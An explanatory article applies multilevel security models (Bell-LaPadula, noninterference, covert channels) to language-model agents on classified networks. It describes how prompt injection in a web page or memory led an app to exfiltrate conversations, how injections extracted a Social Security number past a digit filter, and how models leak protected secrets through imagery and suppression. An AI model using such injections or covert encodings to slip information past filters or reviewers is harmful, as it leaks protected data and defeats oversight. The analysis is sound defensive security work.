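# Bell-LaPadula and multilevel security models applied to language-model agents

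## Classification levels, clearances and what a language-model agent is

Multilevel security means running one computer system that holds information at several classification levels, for users who do not all have permission to see all of it. In the 1970s, researchers working for the US military wrote mathematical rules for such systems, and those rules are still the usual starting point. The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrets with two rules, usually shortened to "no read up, no write down". The Biba model uses similar rules to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Both models date from a time when a program did one fixed job. A language-model agent takes in text from many sources, holds it all in one working space and writes new text from the mixture. Whether the old rules can govern such an agent is now a practical question, because frontier models run on classified US networks.

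### Levels, compartments and clearances

The US government classifies information by the harm its release would cause. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives oversees, allows three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. Everything else is Unclassified, which computer systems treat as a fourth, lowest level. The order is still in force; ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) names it as the source of the three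 levels.

A classification level alone would give too many people access. An officer who works on submarines at Top Secret does not need every Top Secret file about aircraft, so agencies further restrict access to some subjects by placing them in compartments. In its 1988 directive on the security of automated systems, the Department of Defense used "category" for much the same thing. It required formal access approval, meaning documented permission from the owner of the data, before anyone could see a category's contents. Special access programs are the most restrictive. Only the President and a short list of senior officials may create one, and the officials need either a statute that requires it or a finding both that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access are insufficient.

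A clearance is the matching permission for a person, and it too has a level and can include compartments. It does not give its holder access to every file at or below that level. Under the order that ISOO oversees, a person gets access only after an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the particular information for their official work. *A Guide to Understanding Information System Security Officer Responsibilities* (Lee, Flahavin and Lane, 1992), a Defense Department handbook, says that the custodian of the information judges that need, not the person asking for it.

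Everything described so far applies to people, since a program does not sign anything or hold a clearance of its own. A program can read classified files because it runs on behalf of someone who is allowed to read them. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) therefore ties each running program to exactly one human user.

### Dominance and join

Bellovin's lecture slides *Access Control Matrix* (2005) include an example with two users. Pat has a Secret clearance for the compartment Subs, and Chris has a Top Secret clearance for the compartment Planes. Pat can read a Secret file about torpedoes in Subs, but a Top Secret file about sonar in the same compartment is above her level. Chris can read a Confidential file about a runway in Planes. Pat cannot, even though her level is higher than the file's, because she lacks the compartment. Neither user's clearance is higher than the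 other's, because each covers a compartment that the other does not.

The formal version needs a security label, which is a classification level $L$ together with a set of compartments $C$. One label dominates another when it is at least as high and has at least the same compartments:

$$(L_1, C_1) \geq (L_2, C_2) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad L_1 \geq L_2 \ \text{ and } \ C_1 \supseteq C_2$$

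As far as the labels are concerned, a person may read a file when their clearance dominates the file's label. Two labels are not comparable if neither dominates the other, as with Pat and Chris.

The join of two labels is the lowest label that dominates both. To find it, take the higher of the two levels and pool the compartments:

$$(L_1, C_1) \oplus (L_2, C_2) = (\max(L_1, L_2),\ C_1 \cup C_2)$$

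With two levels (Secret and Top Secret) and two compartments (Subs and Planes) there are eight possible labels, since each level can go with no compartment, with either one, or with both. At the bottom is Secret with no compartments and at the top is Top Secret with both. Some pairs from in between:

| First label | Second label | How they compare | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, {Subs} | Secret, {Subs} | The first dominates | Top Secret, {Subs} |
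| Top Secret, {Subs} | Secret, {Planes} | Not comparable | Top Secret, {Subs, Planes} |
| Secret, {Subs} | Secret, {Planes} | Not comparable | Secret, {Subs, Planes} |
| Secret, {Subs} (Pat) | Top Secret, {Planes} (Chris) | Not comparable | Top Secret, {Subs, Planes} |

The last row also shows that neither Pat nor Chris may read a report that draws on both of their files.

A structure like this, in which any two labels have a least label above them both (their join) and a greatest label below them both, is a lattice. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, argued that consistent rules about where information may go nearly require a lattice. Suppose a program may copy a value from object a to object b, and from b to object c. Banning a direct copy from a to c would then achieve nothing, so the rules should permit it. If a program may store a + b in c but may not store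 a there, it can set b to zero and store a anyway, so any object that may receive the combination must also be allowed to receive each part. And if a and b may each flow into objects with c's label, a program can copy them there separately and multiply them, so the rules might as well permit the combination. Together, these arguments make the label of a combination exactly the join of its parts' labels.

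Denning's combining rule gives a function's result the join of its inputs' labels, whatever the function does with those inputs. The result of a function of ten inputs gets the join of all ten labels, even if the function ignores nine of the inputs. This makes the rule simple to apply but sometimes much too strict. The rule can also be too lax. The join of Unclassified labels is always Unclassified, but the order that ISOO oversees lets agencies classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

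The number of possible labels in these lattices grows quickly, because $n$ compartments give $2^n$ possible sets. Sandhu reports a lattice with four levels and eight compartments that reflects common military practice. It has 1,024 possible labels, of which 21 were in use.

### Four ways to run a classified computer

Before a defence computer could handle classified data, an official had to approve it for a particular security mode. The mode depends on how the users' permissions compare with the data on the machine. The table condenses the definitions that Lee and colleagues recorded at the time. For the compartmented mode, the last column gives the requirement they list under "partitioned", the broader Defense Department mode that includes the compartmented mode.

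| Mode | Who uses the machine | What the machine must control |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Everyone has the clearance, the access approval and the need-to-know for all the data | Nothing further |
| System high | Everyone has the clearance and the approval for all the data, but perhaps no need to know some of it | Need-to-know |
| Compartmented | Everyone has a clearance for the most restricted data, but approval and need-to-know only for some of it | Need-to-know and the sensitivity of the data |
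| Multilevel | Some people lack the clearance or the approval for some of the data | Need-to-know, access approval and the sensitivity of the data |

In the dedicated, system high and compartmented modes, every user must have a clearance as high as the most sensitive data on the machine. If the software fails on a Top Secret machine, it exposes a Top Secret file to someone who has a Top Secret clearance but should not have seen that file, so the breach is fairly contained. The same failure in multilevel mode can expose the file to someone with a Secret clearance, or with none. The Department of Defense called this exposure the risk index, which is the gap between the lowest clearance among the users and the most sensitive data on the machine.

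Only the multilevel mode addresses the problem of serving people from a machine that also holds data above their clearance. Operators usually avoid the problem by running everything system high. Since nobody relies on a system high machine to distinguish Secret from Top Secret, all its output counts as Top Secret until someone reviews it. Operators could also process one level in the morning and another in the afternoon, purging the machine in between, which the directive calls periods processing. This is safe if the purge is thorough, but it doesn't help someone who needs both levels at once.

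### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It produces text by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and computing again. The context window holds this sequence and has a fixed maximum length. The model can use only what is in the window and what training has stored in its parameters.

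Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, here called the harness (called "scaffolding" in many papers). The harness first puts the developer's standing instructions and the user's request in the context window. The model then writes text. If that text is a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, a file reader or an email program, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Many agents also have a memory, which is text that the harness saves in one session and adds to the context window in later ones.

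The model can only write a request to open a file or send a message, and the harness carries it out. Conventional security software can therefore block the request before the harness acts on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, bases its whole argument on the possibility of blocking requests this way. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforcing security outside the model.

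*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) divides an agent's input into the system's policy, the user's instruction, retrieved documents and the output of tools. A conventional program would keep these apart with data types, access checks and fixed control flow. A language model receives them in its context window as one sequence, with no point at which access to each part is checked. Developers can put markers around a document to show where it starts and that it is not to be trusted, but the markers are also tokens. They may change what the model is likely to write, but they do not stop the document from influencing it, because the computation of each new token can draw on everything already in the window.

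Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in the data an agent reads that the model takes as an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, in which the app read an attacker's instructions in a document or website and stored them in its memory feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation text. Starting a new conversation did not stop this, because the instructions were still in memory. The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on the model to separate instructions from data. It offers no proof, but it cites enough broken defences to make this a reasonable working assumption for classified systems.

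### An analyst, three sources and two readers

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance asks an agent to help with a supply operation. The agent reads a public web page about a port, a Secret logistics report on shipments through it, and a Top Secret intercept revealing a plan to attack the port. It must then write a Secret email to the staff of a military coalition and an Unclassified paragraph for the press office. This example omits compartments, which would complicate it without changing it much.

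The agent can read all three texts because the analyst's clearance dominates their labels, but writing the drafts causes a problem. All three texts are in the context window when the agent starts to draft, and the join of Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret is Top Secret. By Denning's rule, both drafts get that label, and neither reader is allowed to have them. On a system high machine, the drafts would get the same label and wait for a reviewer. An agent that sends them itself is doing something only the multilevel mode allows, because its output goes straight to people who are not allowed to see some of its input.

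Human analysts routinely read a classified intercept, leave it out and write a harmless paragraph about the port it concerns. The government relies on the analyst's judgement, backed by a background check, a signed agreement and the threat of prosecution. None of these has an obvious counterpart for a language-model agent. It is also hard to tell from an agent's draft whether it has left the intercept out. The agent could copy a date from the intercept, which a reviewer might catch. It could also drop the port from a list of planned routes, and a reader who compared the list with last week's might guess why.

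A correct Secret label is not enough to allow the email to be sent, because some of the coalition staff work for other governments. Under the order that ISOO oversees, an agency may pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government only with that agency's consent or under some other specific authority, such as a statute or the direction of the President.

The web page is the least secret text in the agent's context window, but anyone may have written it. It might contain an instruction to quote the agent's most secret source in the press paragraph, and the agent could leak that source by following it.

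Which rules could let the agent read all three sources and write both texts safely? The texts are safe if the email contains nothing above Secret, the press paragraph contains nothing classified, and the web page cannot steer what the agent writes in either.

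## The Bell-LaPadula rules and what they guarantee

The Bell-LaPadula model specifies when a program on a shared computer may open a file, given the file's label and the clearance of the person running the program. D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed it between 1973 and 1976 at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. In their first report, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), they aimed to certify that no program inside the computer could get unauthorised access to information. They insisted on absolute rather than probabilistic answers.

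### Subjects, objects and the state of the system

A subject is an active program acting for a user, and an object is something it reads or writes, such as a file. At any moment the system is in some state. The 1976 report, which contains the fullest version of the model, describes a state mainly by three things:

- The set of current accesses, $b$. Each entry $(s, o, x)$ means that subject $s$ has object $o$ open in mode $x$.
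- The access matrix, $M$, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell $M_{so}$ lists the modes in which $s$ may open $o$.
- Three functions that give the labels. The subject's clearance is $f_s(s)$, its current level is $f_c(s)$, and the object's label is $f_o(o)$.

A subject's current level is the level at which it is working now. This level can be lower than the subject's clearance, and the clearance must dominate it. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who wants to write a Secret email can start a session at Secret, and the computer treats her programs as Secret for that session.

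In the model, a state is secure if every current access meets three conditions. The simple security property, or "no read up" rule, requires a subject's clearance to dominate the label of anything it can see. The *-property (pronounced "star property") includes the "no write down" rule and uses the subject's current level instead of its clearance. The discretionary security property, the model's version of need-to-know, requires that the access matrix also permit the access ($x \in M_{so}$).

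What the first two conditions require depends on the mode. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the 1976 report in simpler mathematics and separated each mode into seeing and changing:

| Mode | What the subject can do | Simple security property | *-property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | See the object | $f_s(s) \geq f_o(o)$ | $f_c(s) \geq f_o(o)$ |
| Append | Change the object without seeing it | No condition | $f_o(o) \geq f_c(s)$ |
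| Write | See and change the object | $f_s(s) \geq f_o(o)$ | $f_o(o) = f_c(s)$ |

Write mode combines the other two, so the object's label must both dominate the current level and be dominated by it, which means the two must be equal. In her Secret session, the analyst can read the public web page and the Secret logistics report from the earlier example. She can edit Secret files and add lines to a Top Secret log that she cannot read. She cannot open the Top Secret intercept, even though her clearance covers it, and she cannot change an Unclassified file.

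### Why a second rule was needed

The first 1973 report had only the rule against reading up. Bell and LaPadula already saw that a subject could append secret material to a less secret file, where a subject with a lower clearance could read it. To prevent this, they added the *-property in later volumes that year.

A Trojan horse is a useful program that also does something its user does not know about. Suppose somebody has added a few hidden lines of code to the analyst's text editor. The editor runs with her permissions, so it can open the Top Secret intercept. The hidden lines copy the intercept into an Unclassified file, which a spy with no clearance then reads. The editor read something within the analyst's clearance and the spy read an Unclassified file, so neither read up, but the spy has the intercept.

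The analyst could also copy the intercept by hand, but vetting and the threat of prosecution restrain her. They do not restrain the editor, so the *-property limits where a program can write, regardless of what the program is supposed to do. While its current level is Top Secret, the editor cannot open an Unclassified file in any mode that allows changes, so the hidden lines fail. Prompt injection puts an attacker in much the same position without tampering with the program, because the hidden lines can be on a web page that the agent reads.

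The *-property first appeared as a comparison between pairs of files. Anything a subject could change had to have a label dominating the label of everything it could see. Bell and LaPadula then noticed that one label could stand in the middle of all these comparisons, and called it the current level:

$$f_o(\text{anything } s \text{ can see}) \ \leq\ f_c(s)\ \leq\ f_o(\text{anything } s \text{ can change})$$

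Rushby reports that this made the checks much simpler, because the computer could compare each file with one label instead of with every other open file.

The *-property does not apply to trusted subjects, which are programs exempted because someone has judged that they will not misuse the exemption. The model keeps the simple security property because of these subjects. The property is redundant for all other subjects, because their clearance dominates their current level, which dominates everything they can read.

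### The reference monitor

Bell and LaPadula wrote in 1973 that their results would not apply unless the system guaranteed that nothing could violate its access controls, and they called certifying this a central problem of design. James Anderson's October 1972 planning study for the Air Force said such a guarantee would need a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough to verify. The study and the model came out of the same effort. Schell, Downey and Popek, three Air Force officers, wrote in the foreword to their 1972 working notes that the ideas in the notes had influenced both.

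In a language-model agent, the reference monitor would have to be in or below the harness. There it could block tool calls but not control which parts of the context window influence the next sentence the model writes.

### A theorem that proves very little

Bell and LaPadula called their main result the Basic Security Theorem. According to the 1976 version, a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if and only if no step adds an access that breaks the conditions or keeps an existing access that breaks them after labels or permissions change. By the early 1980s, some people were citing the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

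In 1985, McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the theorem is not a reason to believe the model is secure. McLean reversed the *-property so that a subject could write to any object at or below its current level, which let a program copy secrets into unclassified files. He then proved the same theorem for this model. The proof is by induction and works for nearly any property, including one that allows leaks: if the first state has the property and every step preserves it, all later states have it.

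Little disagreement remains on this point. McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had only wanted to show that security can be maintained one step at a time. In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988), Bell agreed that this property makes a definition convenient but does not justify it.

### System Z

The more serious dispute was about the definition itself. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, imagined a computer called System Z with only one kind of action. When a subject requests any access to an object, System Z lowers all subjects and objects to the lowest level, enters the permission in the access matrix and grants the access. All the labels are now equal, so no subject is reading up or writing down, and the matrix permits the access. Every state that System Z can reach meets all three conditions, but every user can read everything.

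This mattered because the Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria relied on models of this kind. McLean quotes their claim that the *-property is enough to stop Trojan horses from compromising information, to which System Z is a counterexample.

Some defenders replied that the model implicitly includes tranquility, the principle that labels do not change while the system is using them. McLean answered that the principle does not appear in the 1976 report. One of the report's sample rules changes an object's label, and he thought a system that never allowed this would be too restrictive to be practical. Bell replied that tranquility was in the first report of 1973. He distinguished strong tranquility, under which an object's label never changes after the system starts, from weak tranquility, under which the label changes only when an authorized subject explicitly requests it.

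The 1973 report gives some support to both men. It first proves its theorem for a system in which labels never change. It then proves a second version for a system that may raise clearances and lower the labels of objects as it runs, and concludes that the system can do so "without security compromise". A system that lowered every file to Unclassified would meet the conditions of this second version. The weakness McLean found was therefore already in the 1973 report, which presented the second version as a useful extension.

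Bell also argued that the model was never meant to capture everything people mean by security. It defines security by three conditions, and a designer can add more. His other argument was that McLean had shown that two definitions disagreed, but not which one was at fault. Algebra textbooks likewise define the greatest common divisor in different ways, so 4 and 6 have one, two or three of them, depending on the definition.

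His other argument was that System Z's rule has a legitimate use. Soldiers who carry a computer near the front need a way to destroy its secrets if they are about to be captured. The computer overwrites all its files and then relabels them Unclassified. Bell wrote that many approved system-high computers had this function.

This example supports McLean more than Bell. The relabelling is safe only because the computer has already overwritten the files, and Bell himself notes that the model does not include the overwriting. A computer that skipped the overwriting would therefore pass the same test. Bell answers that the modeller would notice the odd rule and ask the designer about it. That is sensible, but the modeller would then be finding the problem by talking to the designer rather than by checking the three conditions.

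McLean also claimed that no definition of security based only on secure states can work, and Bell objected that one example cannot prove such a general claim. McLean seems to be right at least about the kind of states the model uses, since they contain no record of earlier labels. A computer whose files are all Unclassified because it never held a secret is in the same state as one that has just relabelled all its secrets as Unclassified, so no condition on that state can distinguish the two.

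The Bell-LaPadula rules are still sound restrictions on access as long as the labels stay fixed. But meeting them is no evidence of security if the labels can change without any control. An agent with a tool for relabelling its own drafts could comply with every access rule and still send the intercept to the press office.

### Memory and covert channels

The 1976 report also lets a subject lower its own current level, as long as its open files are compatible with the new level. McLean found this unsettling. If programs have no memory, the *-property is stricter than it needs to be, because writing to a lower level is harmless when no higher-level file is open. If they do have memory, a program can read a Top Secret file, close it, drop to Unclassified and write what it remembers to an Unclassified file. The rule made sense to him only if a program remembers what it has read until its current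 level changes and then forgets it. A conventional operating system can do this by erasing the program's working memory. For an agent, the harness would have to clear the context window and anything the agent had saved, so the agent would lose the material it was working on.

Even erasing the memory may not be enough. Rushby describes a leak, attributed to P. S. Tasker of MITRE, that complies with every rule in the 1976 report. A Trojan horse running at the Secret level reads a Secret file. It then opens some Unclassified files for reading, which is permitted, choosing them so that the selection encodes the secret. It closes the Secret file and lowers its current level to Unclassified. The system still has a list of the program's open files, so the program reads the list, decodes the secret and writes it to an Unclassified file.

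The list of open files is a covert channel, a path that leaks information through a mechanism not meant for communication. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973. The Bell-LaPadula rules miss this channel because they control what passes through objects, and the model does not treat its list of open files as an object. Real computers have many such channels. For example, a Secret program can send a message to an Unclassified program one bit at a time by filling and emptying a shared disk, because the Unclassified program gets an error if it tries to save a file when the disk is full.

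### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed defining security by what a system's users can observe, without specifying how the system controls access. Their property, noninterference, holds when what low users see does not depend on high data or on what high users do.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a formal version. Let $\alpha$ be any sequence of actions by the system's subjects, starting from a fixed initial state. After $\alpha$, a subject with label $L$ performs an action $a$, and $\text{out}(\alpha, a)$ is what it sees as a result. Let $\text{purge}(\alpha, L)$ be the same sequence after deleting every action by a subject whose label $L$ does not dominate. A system with fixed clearances has noninterference if, for every $\alpha$ and every $a$,

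$$\text{out}(\alpha, a) = \text{out}(\text{purge}(\alpha, L), a)$$

The system must behave toward an Unclassified subject as if no Secret or Top Secret program had ever run. The same requirement applies between labels that are not comparable, so Pat, who has a Secret clearance for Subs, must see the same results whether or not Chris has been working in Planes.

The three lines below comply with the access rules but fail this test. They are a simplified version of another leak that Rushby described in 1986. A Secret program runs the first two lines, and an accomplice at the Unclassified level runs the third.

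```
bit = read(secret_report)                     # at Secret
if bit == 1: set_label(empty_file, SECRET)    # at Secret
print(try_to_open(empty_file))                # at Unclassified
```

The first line reads at the program's own level. The second raises the file's label, which the 1976 rules permit an untrusted subject to do if nobody at a lower level has the file open. In the third, the accomplice asks to read the file, and the system correctly refuses if it is now Secret. The accomplice learns the bit even though no one has read up or written down. The definition compares this sequence with a purged one that omits the two Secret actions. In the purged sequence, the file stays Unclassified and the accomplice can always open it. When the bit is 1, the accomplice is refused in the full sequence but not in the purged one, so the system does not meet the definition.

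Rushby's 1992 report also shows how the two approaches fit together. He proves that the simple security property and the *-property do guarantee noninterference if labels never change and the system meets three assumptions about its reference monitor:

- What a subject sees depends only on objects that it may see.
- When a subject changes an object, the new value depends only on objects that the subject may see.
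- A subject changes only objects that it may change.

For the main step of the proof, suppose one subject can change an object and another can see it. The *-property requires the object's label to dominate the first subject's label, and the simple security property requires the second subject's label to dominate the object's. The second subject's label therefore dominates the first's, so the policy permits information to flow from the first subject to the second. It follows that if one subject must not influence another, it cannot change any object the other can see.

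This result does not apply to the three-line program, because that program changes a label. It also does not apply to the full disk, even though the labels there are fixed, because the error message depends on something the Unclassified program has no permission to see, which breaks the first assumption. So the old rules are adequate for a machine that meets all of these conditions, and noninterference is the standard for judging whether it does.

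### Testing an agent by what its readers see

An access rule can check whether an agent opened the intercept and which file it wrote to, but it cannot detect that the agent dropped a port from a list because of something in the intercept. A test based on noninterference could detect this. It would run the agent once with the Top Secret intercept available and once without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the drafts for the coalition staff and the press office. If the port disappears only when the intercept is available, the drafts depend on the intercept, whatever their labels. The same comparison works for search queries, the order of tool calls and anything else a low reader could observe.

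The definition of noninterference needs adjusting because Rushby's system always gives the same output for the same sequence of actions, whereas a language model usually picks its tokens at random, so two drafts can differ even when nothing has leaked. The tester has to use the same random choices in both runs or compare how often each output appears over many runs. It is then hard to give the absolute answers that Bell and LaPadula demanded. A consistent difference between the runs is strong evidence of a leak, but a hundred matching pairs do not rule one out, because noninterference covers every possible input and a prompt injection might work only with a phrase that no tester tried. A guarantee has to come from how the system is built, for instance from writing the press paragraph in a separate run that receives nothing derived from the intercept.

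Noninterference is also too strict for some work that agencies want done. An approved release violates it, because a low reader sees something that depends on high data. Rushby's report extends the definition so that information may flow from Top Secret to Confidential through a designated downgrader, but not directly.

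## Why a context window breaks the model's picture of a program

The Bell-LaPadula rules let a program read a Top Secret file, close it, lower its current level to Secret and write a Secret file. A program that remembered the file could carry its secrets down with it, and an agent has to remember what it reads in order to do its job. The case against letting it write at the lower level has three premises:

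1. A subject that has read high data can safely write at a lower level only if it retains nothing of that data.
2. An agent retains what it has read in its context window.
3. Any token the language model writes can depend on any token in the window.

If all three are true, then until the harness discards the context window, anything the agent writes must carry the join of the labels of everything it has read.

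### A program with no memory of its own

In McLean's formal statement of the model, the *-property stops an untrusted subject from having read access at one level and write access at a lower level at the same time. It does not cover a subject that reads first and writes later. Gollmann's lecture slides *Bell-LaPadula Model* help explain why this could look safe. The subjects are processes (running programs), and processes "have no memory of their own". A process keeps its data in memory segments, which are labeled objects, like files. Before a process drops from Top Secret to Secret, the operating system has to check that the change causes no violation, so the process must give up any Top Secret segment it can read. It therefore loses access to whatever it stored from the intercept.

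Gollmann presents this temporary drop as one of two ways for a high-level subject to send a legitimate message to a lower level. The other is to exempt the sender as a trusted subject. He adds that when Bell and LaPadula applied their model to the Multics operating system, the operation that changes a subject's current level was not meant to be implemented.

This scheme can accommodate a context window if the harness treats the window as an object. The language model sees the window and adds to it, which amounts to write access, and write access requires the object's label to equal the subject's current level. The harness must therefore label the window Top Secret before the intercept enters it, and the agent cannot return to Secret while it keeps the window. The old rules work in this case, but they fail if someone treats the agent as an ordinary process, tracks only its open files, and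 lets it drop to Secret after it closes the intercept, because the intercept's text is still in the window.

### Every token can depend on the whole window

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built the second and third premises into a small programming language for agents. A conversation is a series of prompts $p$ and responses $r$, and the language model $M$ computes each response from everything before it:

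$$r_{i+1} = M(p_1 + r_1 + \dots + p_i + r_i + p_{i+1})$$

If the conversation so far has label $L_1$ and the new prompt has label $L_2$, the response and the extended conversation both get $L_1 \oplus L_2$, following Denning's rule for combining labels. Because each response becomes part of the next input, the label cannot fall while the conversation continues. Deleting the intercept from the context window would not lower the label if the agent's summary of it stayed there, since the summary has the same label.

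A program in this language can lower the label only by discarding text. The command `clear` empties the conversation. The command `fork` runs a side conversation and then discards it, but any answer it returns keeps its own label.

Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem for this language. If two programs differ only in data that a reader is not allowed to see, the results that the reader is allowed to see are the same. The proof treats the language model as an unknown function, so it holds whatever the model writes, even under prompt injection. The theorem ignores what a reader could learn from whether the program finishes, and it assumes that the same input always produces the same response. It also restricts how programs may inspect labels, because with three or more levels the result of such a check can leak information. Classified systems usually have at least three levels,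 so a harness for them would need that restriction.

Other designs use the same rule for labels. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the agent's label rises when it reads a sensitive record, and everything the agent derives from its context inherits that label. FIDES, an earlier system described in *SPA* (2026), combines the labels of everything its planner has read.

However, the third premise is only about what is possible. If a press paragraph took nothing from the intercept, its label would be needlessly high, and a method for attributing drafts to their sources might show this. A simpler proposal is to tell the language model to leave the intercept out.

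### Telling the model to keep a secret

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven language models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked each for a short story. One instruction was not to mention the word or hint at it. A stronger one was to avoid any theme, image or wording that someone could associate with it. The same model then acted as a guesser, picking which of two stories went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. In a harder test, the guesser read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

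| Model | Right story, "do not reveal" | Right story, "actively hide" | Word named, "do not reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

No story contained its secret word, but the models revealed it through setting and imagery. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Scores well below 50% also count as leakage, because they mean the guesser was consistently wrong. When GPT-5.4 was actively hiding a word, reversing the guesser's answers would have made them correct 91% of the time. DeepSeek's 47% is the only score in that column that chance could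 explain.

The stronger instruction helped. Across all seven models, the guesser named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the first instruction and in 2 of 210 under the second. But avoiding a subject can be as revealing as mentioning it. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who had seen the other stories could work out the word from what was missing, just as the coalition staff might notice a port missing from a list of routes.

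Leakage depended on how much freedom the task gave the model. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secrets. With five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked. This suggests a form with fixed fields would be safer than a paragraph of prose. The secrets were single words in prompts that contained little else, and Holtzman and West accept that a longer prompt might mask them.

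Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested numbers instead. They told eight commercial models to protect a random number and then gave them harmless tasks, such as listing numbers of the same length. For each model they trained decoders, programs that guess the secret from the model's answers. None of the models revealed its number in response to 160 direct requests, but the decoders did much better:

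- With two-digit secrets, the best decoder recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- With four digits, it got the exact number 82% of the time from Opus, where chance would be one in 10,000.
- With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini, against 10% by chance.
- GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

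These are the best cases from many prompts. Requests for numbers leaked the most and open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing, so a date in the intercept might be more likely to leak through a table of delivery dates than through the surrounding prose.

Fairoze and colleagues think the cause is suppression, meaning that the model avoids writing the number it has to protect. If a model asked for random two-digit numbers never writes 47, someone who sees enough of its lists can infer that 47 is the protected number. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, although this mostly reflects the gap between the two resistant models and the rest. When the researchers put several numbers in the context and told the model to protect one, the decoder recovered only that one. Emphatic instructions increased leakage from Opus. The decoder got 5% of digits right after a terse instruction and 64% after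 a long, detailed one.

This does not mean that agencies should stop giving such instructions. When Holtzman and West gave the models a word without asking for secrecy, the guesser picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models tested this way. Asking for secrecy lowered that rate for all four, while the rate for the fifth model, Opus, stayed at 78%. So an instruction can reduce one kind of leak while creating another.

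Neither study shows that a coalition officer could work out the plan of attack from the analyst's email. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover free-text secrets, and their decoders had to be given the number's length. In a test closer to office work, they tried to tell from Opus's routine writing whether a particular fact about a user was in the model's context. With false alarms held to 2.4%, their decoder detected 14% of the facts that were present, against 8% for a language model looking for explicit mentions. The gain is modest and comes from one user's profile.

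An attacker would also need access to the model to train a decoder. That may be easy, because the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models on its classified systems, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Tuning the model for the military might weaken the attack, since the decoders transferred only partly between models.

The two studies undermine the idea that a draft is free of the intercept's influence if it doesn't mention the intercept. Newer models may not solve this, since leakage tended to rise with capability in both studies. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make the model's output almost equally likely whatever the secret is, which is close to requiring noninterference. If the secret is a short number, developers could train the model to write every possible number equally often. If the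 secret is in ordinary language, nobody knows the full set of alternatives, so it is unclear how to train for this.

### Why the model cannot be its own reference monitor

A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A language model fails all three requirements.

A reference monitor cannot check every access because the model draws on the whole window at once to compute the next token. The model never makes a separate request to read the intercept, so the monitor has no request to refuse. Holtzman and West also suggest that a model has to attend to a word in order to avoid it. If they are right, a model uses a secret even when withholding it. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine the models' internal computations.

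A language model also cannot resist tampering, because an attacker's text arrives in the same context window as the security instructions. Fairoze and colleagues gave personal-assistant agents a nine-digit Social Security number. They made 350 direct requests to each model, and none revealed any of the number. With a prompt injection, they extracted the whole number in 52 of 70 trials from Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini never wrote the number openly, so a filter searching for those digits would have found nothing.

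Holtzman and West tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and no known method can prove how a network that large will treat a secret in every possible context. Using a small model is not much of a solution. The two smallest Llama models leaked nothing in the same test, but probably because they were less able to follow their instructions and vary their writing.

Some designers use a second language model as the guard. AirGapAgent uses a separate model to select the data the agent may access. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) criticises designs that leave security decisions to a language model at run time, on grounds of security or speed. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a second model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output if the two are unrelated in meaning. This second model's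 separate context window keeps out most of what could mislead the agent. But text can look unrelated to a secret and still carry information about it, as the stories about lighthouses and the lists of numbers show.

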